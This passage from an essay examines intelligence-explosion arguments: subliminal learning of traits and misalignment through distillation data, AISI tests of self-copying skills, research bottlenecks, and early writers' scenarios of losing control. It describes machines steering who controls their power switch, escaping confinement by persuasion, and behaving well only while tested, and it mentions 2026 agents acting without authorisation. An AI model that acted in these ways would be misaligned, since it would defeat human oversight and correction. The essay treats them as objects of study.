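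Distillation takes far more computation than passing on a note, because the teacher has to produce the examples and the student has to train on them. But it can move skill between networks of different sizes and designs, and the student can take much less computation to run. Distillation tends to lose whatever the examples don't cover.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Distillation can also transfer things that nobody chose to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could acquire its teacher's preferences from data that seemed unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning.

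In a typical version of the experiment, researchers tell the teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. Afterwards the student names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass through numbers in the same way.

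The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. A toy example shows why this might matter. Suppose one weight, *w*, affects both a model's score for owls, which is 5*w*, and its score for writing the number 7, which is 3*w*. At first *w* is 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *w* to 1.2, so its owl score rises from 5 to 6 and its score for 7 rises from 3 to 3.6. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to write 7 as often as the teacher also ends up with *w* = 1.2, so its owl score rises to 6 too. In a different base model, the weight that affects the score for 7 might also affect the score for tractors rather than owls.

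Real networks spread a preference over a huge number of weights, but Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with measurements inside networks. The internal direction that represents a trait in one model helped to predict text that the same model had produced while it had that trait, but was less reliable on another model's text.

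Later work has weakened the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models with public histories, so they could change one shared property at a time. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did.

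| Teacher and student (number-sequence experiments) | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model isn't necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. Part of the hidden signal was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the transfer, while OLMo students showed only 5% to 36%.

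Researchers have disagreed more sharply over whether subliminal learning is an accident of one training method. LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with less computation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. One student model was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals with that prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen.

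Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about LoRA in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They found that any limit on how freely the student could change made the transfer stronger. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. Full training could still transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer with full training. Calling the transfer an artifact of LoRA therefore seems too strong, though Nief and colleagues' results on prompts are a good reason to think the channel is unreliable.

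These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and the students learned nothing useful from the numbers. The experiments matter here because developers often train a new model on text from an earlier one, and the two sometimes share a base model. Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from that text may not stop the new model from acquiring it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits that are only related to the teacher's, so a test for the original trait could miss them.

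### One model in many bodies

Good expected his main machines to design "low-grade robots", which would take orders from people. The robots' "brains" would probably be in the main machines, which would communicate continually with the robots' bodies. Such a robot would need no education of its own, and improving the main machine would improve every robot at once.

*Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes one Gemini model, with its weights fixed, controlling three kinds of simulated robot arm. The researchers changed only the software that handled sensing and movement. Average success on four tasks was 90.0%, 88.8% and 86.2%. These averages make the system look a little better than it is, because all three arms succeeded every time on the three tasks that involved cubes. On the fourth, fitting a nut, they succeeded 60%, 55% and 45% of the time, with 20 attempts per arm. When the model had to pass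 an object from one arm to another, it succeeded only 5% of the time.

Delay is a practical problem for Good's continual communication. If a reply takes a fifth of a second and a robot's hand is moving at one metre a second, the hand travels 20 centimetres before the reply arrives. Designers therefore usually split the robot's "brain" between two places, using software in or near the robot for fast corrections and a large model elsewhere to choose the next action.

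Robot models can also apply a skill learned on one body to another. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports training a model on data from a UR3, an arm with six joints, and then using it to control a Flexiv arm with seven. The model succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on the first arm and 62.2% on the second. It specifies where the robot's hand should go and how it should turn. Each arm's own software then works out the joint angles, which couldn't be used directly on an arm with a different number of joints.

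This shared description seems to account for much of the transfer between robots. In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), a model succeeded 55.0% of the time on four tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the target robot. Two versions that lacked parts of the shared description succeeded 7.5% and 12.5% of the time.

Other models lose much of their skill when moved to a different robot. *PointPilot* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, a published model called X-VLA picked up a roller in 100% of attempts on a familiar robot, 79% on one unfamiliar robot and 21% on another. PointPilot's own model, which predicts how the object should move, succeeded in 98%, 85% and 79% of attempts on the same robots. The range of bodies also matters. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports 43.3% success over ten new bodies, compared with 7.1% for the best earlier method it tested. A robot's skill depends partly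 on its body, whereas a language model's weights work equally well on any suitable computer.

### Copying without permission

The early argument doesn't require a machine that copies itself, because companies have good reasons to copy their models. Whether a machine could copy itself without permission is mainly a question about control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills a machine would need to do this.

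AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tasks in controlled environments. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI nevertheless considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the test tasks are simplified and a model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a process had six independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all six about 5% of the time. Models were also weaker at the later stages than at the early ones. AISI explains that the tests work best as evidence of inability, because a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't do the whole process, but a model that can do them all might still fail at it. AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to copy themselves.

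These results stop in 2025, and models have become considerably more capable since. They are better evidence of how quickly the skills were improving than of what the newest models can do.

### More copies or more ability

Copying a model adds another worker but does not improve the best machine. Distillation can make a weak machine much better, but it usually brings the student closer to the teacher without improving the teacher. Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind requires the best machine to keep improving, so new ability has to come first. Copying then determines how quickly each improvement is put to use, including in designing the next machine.

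*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. For some purposes the two are partly interchangeable. For example, a large workforce of ordinary ability can process many insurance claims.

Making more copies of a machine doesn't help it design a better one if the next improvement is beyond every copy. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding a better design, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 have more than 99%. But copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so their attempts are never fully independent.

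Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that copies of an artificial researcher compete with experiments for chips. It concludes that a company should run no copies if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher. This goes too far, since copies can also write code and find faults in experiments that people designed. But where chips are scarce, better ideas are probably worth more than additional workers.

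Copies can also produce new ability when their work can be checked reliably. A company can run a thousand attempts at a hard problem, keep the few that pass a test, and train the next model on those. The test picks out the equivalent of Turing's one lucky machine in 1,024, and the training passes on what it learned. R1-Zero's reward training worked in a similar way.

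## What could slow or stop the growth

Good considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he gave no reason. If there was a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope for an explosive development in science would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to raise it.

Growth in machine intelligence almost certainly has a ceiling, so the more important question is how high it is. Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could still lose an unfair game, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system far ahead. Growth could reach a lower ceiling first, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of that chip. An explosion could stop at any of these levels, or earlier if the first machine lacks something it needs to continue.

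None of these limits is obviously tied to the level of human intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to pass through a birth canal, and engineers building a machine face neither restriction. This is a good reason to expect that machines could surpass the best human minds, but it doesn't show whether they could be twice as good or a million times as good.

### Problems of size

Good worried that a very large brain might be impossible to organise. Training a model presents a similar problem, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Suppose one training step takes a single chip 100 seconds, several chips can share the work equally, and each chip adds 0.1 seconds of communication. Ten chips take 11 seconds, with 10 for the work and 1 for communication. A hundred chips also take 11 seconds, with 1 for the work and 10 for communication, so the extra 90 chips save no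 time.

Better networks and better ways of dividing the work have raised this limit considerably. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 chips in 2024, although the scale made training more difficult. It reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware.

R. A. Fairthorne, a British information scientist, gave Good a different warning in private. He thought that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few parts, and compared this to the scale effect in mechanical engineering. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a bridge, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-section of its supports is only four times as large. Each square centimetre carries twice the load, so a small model may stand even if the full-sized bridge would collapse.

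Fairthorne's warning applies to pessimists as well as optimists. The full GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but the next largest version, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, got fewer than 10%. Someone who had tested only the smaller version could easily have concluded that such models can't do arithmetic.

### Easy problems first

*Time* reported that at Teddington in 1958, Bar-Hillel doubted that machines would soon be able to find the relevant information in a mass of literature. He was right for three decades. In 1988, someone searching a database still had to guess which keywords the useful articles contained, and then read the articles. Language models can now choose the keywords and read the articles, though they make mistakes.

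His reasons were more general than this forecast. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his account of machine translation, where quick early progress had convinced many researchers that a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel gave the now-famous example "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen is a child's enclosure, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain that fact, and he thought it absurd to expect anyone to supply a machine with every fact of this kind. His objection was sound for programs whose knowledge people had to enter by hand, but it doesn't apply to language models, which learn such facts from text.

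Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, saw the same pattern of early success and unexpected difficulty in game playing and problem solving. He thought researchers wrongly assumed that all intelligent activity lay on one continuum, so any success brought them closer to human intelligence. He wrote that by that standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon.

Dreyfus argued that people can do things a digital computer can't. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, and only then works through possible moves. A reader can leave a word's meaning vague until the rest of the sentence makes it clear. He thought a computer would have to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix the meaning of any, since each depends on the others. He concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that further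 progress would need a completely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only existing prototype.

### The combinatorial explosion

Chess is difficult because the number of possibilities multiplies at every turn. Suppose each player always has 30 legal moves. After two moves by each side there are 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sequences, and after five by each side there are about 590 trillion. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about 19 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times as fast would need only a week, but looking one more move ahead for each side would take it about 17 years.

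This growth is called a combinatorial explosion. In a survey written for Britain's Science Research Council in 1972, after two months of study, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill considered it a general cause of AI's disappointments. The council published the survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill believed that the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search, had quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers in theorem proving. Programs succeeded only when people had built in much detailed knowledge about one subject, which counted against hopes for a general method. He thought recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach". After his survey, British universities and funders lost confidence in AI research for almost a decade.

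John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to Lighthill's argument in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was usually a device for reducing it. For example, if a chess program can pick out three promising moves at each turn, it has to check only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences instead of 590 trillion. The hard part is finding a heuristic that rarely discards the best move.

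McCarthy admitted that some researchers had been too optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving. He also lost a £250 bet on how good chess programs would be by 1978.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a much angrier reply to Dreyfus in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that a problem had no solution, and of judging all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. He added that a program had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

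Papert was right about size. A single H100 chip can do more than a hundred million times as many calculations a second as the fastest computer of 1965, though at lower precision. But size alone would not have been enough, as the chess numbers show. Learning supplied the heuristics that researchers could not write down. By the late 1990s neural networks were reading the handwriting on a substantial share of American cheques. In 2018 AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but its network had learned which moves were worth examining.

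Here a digital computer has something close to the skill that Dreyfus said such machines could not have. He was mostly right about programs made of explicit rules, but he wrongly assumed that a digital computer could run only programs of that kind, even though Samuel's checkers program had already learned its own weights.

The combinatorial explosion remains a problem, including in the design of AI systems. If a researcher faces 20 yes-or-no choices about a new model, there are 1,048,576 possible designs. Testing each for an hour would take one computer about 120 years. Better judgement reduces the number of tests, but some are still necessary.

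### The part that stays slow

Waiting for experiments limits the speed of research, just as work that only people can do limits it. Suppose an AI project takes 90 days of thinking and writing code and 10 days of waiting. Even if machines do the 90 days of work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can become at most ten times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer hardware in 1967. If machines speed up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by

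1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If the machines do the same 90% of the work ten times as fast rather than instantly, the 100-day project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speed-up of only 5.3 times. If they can do 99% of the work instantly, the maximum speed-up rises to 100 times.

The cap of ten assumes that the remaining 10 days never change. Machines that plan better might find half the experiments unnecessary, which would cut the project to 5 days and raise the speed-up to 20. Machines could also produce so many ideas that experiments have to wait for chips, which would lengthen the 10 days. The remaining share of work is therefore a poor basis for a permanent limit, although it can be a good guide to the next few years.

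### Can researchers replace computing power?

Computing power for experiments is probably the most disputed bottleneck. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that only a small part of that research spending went to the final training of released models. If experiments need that much computing power, adding millions of artificial researchers without adding chips might achieve little.

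Ord explains that the simplest growth model, in which machines do all the research, has no separate term for experiments. In that model, chips matter only because they determine how much AI labour a company can run.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, researchers and computing power are like the two wheels of a bicycle, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At σ = 1 or above, enough extra labour can produce any speed-up with a fixed number of chips. Between these values there is a cap. If labour and computing power are equally important to begin with, a standard production formula puts the cap at 2^(σ/(1 − σ)):

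| σ | Largest speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A small error in σ can therefore make the difference between a modest speed-up and an explosion, and estimates of it differ widely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One calculation gave about 2.6, which would mean no cap, and another gave a value close to zero.

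The two results conflict because they count computing power differently. The higher estimate treats an hour of chip time as equally useful in any year. Chip time became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if chip time could easily replace researchers' work. The lower estimate counts experiments close in size to the best current models. A company whose chip time and largest models both grow tenfold can run ten times as many small experiments, but only as many large ones as before.

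Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. They often can, and developers routinely use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. But Fairthorne's warning applies here too. Researchers would have learned little about how to improve three-digit addition from an experiment on the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that the bottleneck would probably not prevent acceleration, at least at first, because as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at any given level of ability. The argument is reasonable if researchers can learn enough from models of a fixed ability, but weaker if they always need to test models near the current best.

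Data from four companies can't settle the question, especially because people did nearly all the research in those years. An AI company could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power for six months and comparing their progress. It could then repeat the trial with different amounts of AI labour.

El Louadi thinks the record shows that outside computing power is responsible for AI's progress. He compares a smooth line of improvement from 2012 to 2025 with the sharply rising curves that an explosion would produce. But he calculated that line from the growth in training computation, using a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from the computation used to train it. This method could not have shown any contribution from better software, so the smooth line is not evidence that software contributed nothing.

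### Time, data, chips and electricity

More chips can't always make an experiment finish sooner. Training happens in steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. A run of a million steps at five seconds each takes 58 days. A company with twice as many chips can do two such runs at once, but it may not be able to halve the time either one takes. This limit matters most when researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next.

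Data is another possible limit. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) of usable public text written by people, and expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. A shortage of text would matter less if models could learn from problems they solve themselves, as AlphaZero learned from its own games. That works well when a program can check the answer. Ord points out that without such a check, progress may level off even with unlimited computing power.

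He also notes that the available data leaves out a lot of knowledge that people can't put into words. The editor of Good's 1962 essay had similarly suggested that human scientists might have an advantage in some fields because they get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Cameras and other sensors can now record some of those experiences, but a recording of a chemist at work doesn't contain what the chemist smelled or felt. Robots could collect this information, but only as fast as physical processes allow.

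Physical testing takes time that greater intelligence can't always shorten. If a drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks over five years, a better scientist can design a better trial, and might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result, but can't observe five years of effects in a week. Chip-making is also slow, since an advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory and a new factory takes years to build.

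The chips also need electricity. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so a million of them need up to 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station, and cooling and other equipment add to that. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected this to rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. That is growth of roughly 15% a year, which is fast for an electricity system but very slow compared with an intelligence explosion.

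These delays limit hardware growth more than software growth. A more efficient algorithm can run on existing chips, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about fivefold since the end of 2024. An explosion that began in software might therefore continue for some time before it needed new factories or power stations. How long depends on how much software can improve on the same chips, which nobody knows.

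### Sceptics of self-improvement

Some sceptics doubt that self-improvement leads to an explosion even if no particular input runs short. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential.

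Benthall pointed out that resistance might rise too, for instance because a system finds the easy improvements first. Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find is similar. Suppose effort equals intelligence, *I*, and resistance equals 1 + *I*. Intelligence then grows at a rate of 0.5 a year when *I* is 1 and 0.9 a year when *I* is 9. The rate approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the graph of intelligence over time is nearly a straight line.

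He then looked for such resistance in prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. In his model, the system starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Once it revises them perfectly, it can't do so more accurately, and its hardware limits how fast it can calculate. It also needs data to improve its starting probabilities intelligently, and it has to interact with the world to get more data. So a system that only rewrites its own code will run out of ways to predict better.

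Benthall's argument is a good one against a machine that becomes all-knowing without new hardware or data. But perfect calculation is a very distant limit, and the 700-fold fall in the computing power needed to match GPT-2 suggests that software had much room for improvement. An AI company can also buy chips and collect data. Benthall accepted that his argument was not decisive, and he did not measure how quickly resistance rises. If it rises more slowly than effort, growth can still speed up.

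Ramez Naam, a software engineer and writer, argued in 2010 that self-improving superhuman systems already exist. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes his example of the chip company Intel, where large teams of people and computers design the next generation of chips. Faster chips allow better simulations and design software, which help the teams design faster chips. Yet this did not lead to runaway growth at Intel, which grew more slowly as it got larger, as most technology companies do.

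Naam is right that a feedback loop can run for decades without exploding. But he measured growth mostly in revenue and staff, which depend on how many customers a company can find. Intel's chips themselves improved exponentially for decades, even though faster chips did not give the company more engineers.

Vinding adds that hardware and energy may limit progress more than the number of human programmers does. He argues that both would soon hold back software work if a million times as many agents were doing it, and that improving them is a job for the whole economy. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. This seems right for growth that continues long enough, but it leaves out the period when software could improve without new chips.

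François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued more broadly in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always adapted to particular surroundings, and that most human ability lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains. He thought a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings. He also described science as a self-improving system in which exponentially more resources have produced only linear progress.

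Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, replied that human brains evolved for prehistoric life, yet people have reached the Moon, so intelligence can be useful far outside the environment it evolved in. Language models also start with much of what civilisation has written down, so they don't have to rediscover it. Chollet's claim about science depends on how he judged the importance of discoveries. However, he was right that a machine's achievements depend on more than its design, since even a brilliant artificial physicist would need a particle accelerator to answer some questions.

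Human population is the longest record of a self-improving system, and its growth did accelerate. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over about a million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more ideas, and better technology could support more people. The acceleration ended in the second half of the twentieth century, when families in richer countries had fewer children and greater wealth no longer led to more people. An intelligence explosion would require better software to keep producing more or better researchers, and a shortage of chips to run them or their experiments could end the acceleration in much the same way.

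## Why the early writers expected people to lose control

A machine more intelligent than any person would not automatically be in charge. Isaac Newton was far cleverer than the monarchs he served, but he never came close to ruling England. The early writers therefore needed another reason to expect people to lose control. They gave several, some of which apply even to a machine with no desires.

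### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing (1951) ended his talk for *The '51 Society* by predicting that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted by lukeprog). He had just said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. This explains why they might become cleverer than people, but not why being cleverer would give them power.

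His reference to *Erewhon* partly fills the gap, because the machines in Butler's novel can take control without winning a fight. A treatise in the novel argues that people depend on machines so completely that they would die out within six weeks if every machine disappeared. A society that dependent would keep its machines running almost whatever happened.

In his Third Programme talk of the same year, Turing allowed that people might be able to keep machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that people would still "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

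IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* takes the passage as a joke because Turing added that the pig or the rat might also supersede humanity one day. He was partly joking, but he was also contrasting the animals with machines. Pigs and rats had not become much more intelligent in all the time people had lived with them. The danger from machines was closer, he said, and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Wilks's shortened quotation leaves out the animals, which makes Turing sound more solemn than he was.

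### Acting before anyone understands

Wiener argued that people could lose control even if machines were no cleverer than they are, because a machine can finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, and criticism then comes too late. He compared this to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall.

In an invented example, a clerk approves 12 refunds an hour. Her employer replaces her with a program that is no cleverer but approves 200 a minute. Both misread the same rule, and a manager needs four hours to notice the mistake, find its cause and correct it. In that time the clerk would approve 48 refunds and the program would approve 48,000.

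The company could make the program stop after every 1,000 decisions and wait four hours while the manager checks them. The program makes 1,000 decisions in five minutes, so it would be working about 2% of the time. It would still be 20 times as fast as the clerk, but a competitor's program that ran without checks would be 49 times as fast as the checked one. The company could keep control this way, but under pressure it may not want to accept the delay.

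A power switch doesn't solve Wiener's problem, because people also need to know when to use it. He compared people who lack that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because he can't sense where his limbs are. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have stopped production on any day, but he found out six months too late that he should have.

Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted,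 the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

He also made a different argument about slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and he thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". A clever Greek slave in Rome must often have controlled his duller master. But the slave had interests of his own, and Samuel denied in his reply that a machine has a will at all. The argument about timing is better because it would apply even to a machine without interests, such as the refund program.

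### A machine docile enough to explain

In the best-known sentence of his 1965 paper, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people often leave out this condition.

Good offered no method of control himself, and left the machine to invent one along with everything else. But people would have to trust the machine's answer before they had the method that was supposed to make it trustworthy. It is like asking a new accountant, whose work nobody else at the firm can follow, how to catch a dishonest accountant. A dishonest one would leave a gap in the answer, but it might look the same as an honest accountant's answer.

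People may be able to check a method of control that they could not find themselves, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, nobody can quickly find the two prime factors of a suitable 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. A method of control is harder to check, because the natural test is to apply it and watch how the machine behaves, and a machine that recognises the test might behave well only while it lasts.

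In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion would lead either to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was for people to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1982 he returned to the idea of asking the machine. Philosophers had failed to settle the principles of ethics in 2,500 years, so he suggested that one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it what they are. This is circular in the same way as his 1965 condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

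### Who holds the switch

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, considered the suggestion that people could be ready to cut off the machine's power. He thought the machine could influence who controlled the power switch. It might recommend that its operators be well-paid older men, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

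The early steps in this story are only advice, and each would sound reasonable. Most employers would want well-paid, experienced operators anyway. People could refuse at any point until the robots took over, but they would need a reason, and the machine's previous advice would presumably have been good. In his 1962 essay, Good had joked that sensible suggestions would be effective if they came from machines in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

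Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. His example needs a machine that acts to stay switched on, but the machine need not fear being switched off. If someone has told it to keep a power station running without interruption, an operator who likes to shut things down is an obstacle to the job.

Vernor Vinge made a related argument about confining a machine. In *Technological Singularity* he asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. If such a master took a day to consider a request, the prisoner would have about 2,700 years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. But however long the prisoner has to think, one who can only send messages still has to persuade or deceive someone outside, which brings the problem back to Good's operators.

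### One machine or several rivals

Early on, Good hoped for a political solution. In 1962 he thought there should eventually be only one of these machines, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government, and in 1970 he was still proposing a "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation.

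The plan does not explain how to do the difficult part. Two governments that distrusted each other would have to let their most valuable machines merge, and the United Nations would then have to control a machine that had already made the biggest decision for itself. With only one machine, people also could not compare its advice with a rival's.

In 1966, C. Maxwell Cade predicted that competition between states to use superhuman machines would end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he reasoned that building such a machine would take a major national effort, so any state that had paid for one would want to get the most out of it. A government that restricted the machine's information would get worse advice, while one that didn't would in effect surrender control to the machine's judgement. A state led by such a machine would soon dominate the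 world, so other states would have to install "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to those that had.

Ministers hand this machine one decision after another because a rival state might do it first, so the machine gains control without seizing it. Each minister may be acting sensibly. Vinge later applied the same reasoning to attempts to stop the research. He thought the competitive advantage of every advance was so compelling that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

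Cade assumed too easily that the country with the best advice would dominate, since a small country with a brilliant machine would still be limited by its size. He also gave no weight to agreements. States have strong reasons to let computers decide on nuclear retaliation, where minutes matter, but in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement has no means of enforcement, but it shows that rivals can recognize the danger of being pushed into giving up control and acknowledge it together.

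### Reasons to expect people to stay in charge

People can lose control of a process that has no aims, such as a forest fire. The usual objection to these arguments, that machines have no drives of their own, therefore counts against Good's scheming machine and Wiener's slave but not against the refund program or the mechanical ministers.

People can stop using a machine that causes trouble, as they regularly do with aircraft and medicines, usually after something has gone wrong. Butler's treatise suggests that this becomes difficult once too many other things depend on the machine. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all ran on one model could not withdraw it in an afternoon, as a company can with a chatbot.

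Good wanted to go ahead because he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat connects this with the dangers of the time, above all the nuclear arms race. Suppose, again with invented figures, that humanity has a 1% chance of destroying itself each year, and that the machine would remove this risk. A ten-year delay would then mean an almost 10% chance of destruction. The delay would be worthwhile only if the extra time reduced the danger from the machine by more than that.

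Good later changed his mind and came to a view much like Cade's. In a biographical note that he wrote for an award in 1998 but never read aloud, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Barrat obtained the note from Good's former assistant. Good wrote that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over. He added that he thought people were lemmings.

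### The pauses of 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had acted on real computer systems without authorisation.

Critics of the early argument had always said people could stop, and OpenAI then did so for a while. In August it announced a two-week pause in reward training for models it was preparing for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In late September, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported a second, broader pause covering its most capable models.

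In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the analogy was imperfect because no formal agreement bound the companies. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them. Employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier".

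Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same phrase for his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluator by early December.

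The pauses did not last, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). The pauses show that a company can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice, but we can learn little from them about whether it could stop for years or would stop while a rival carried on.

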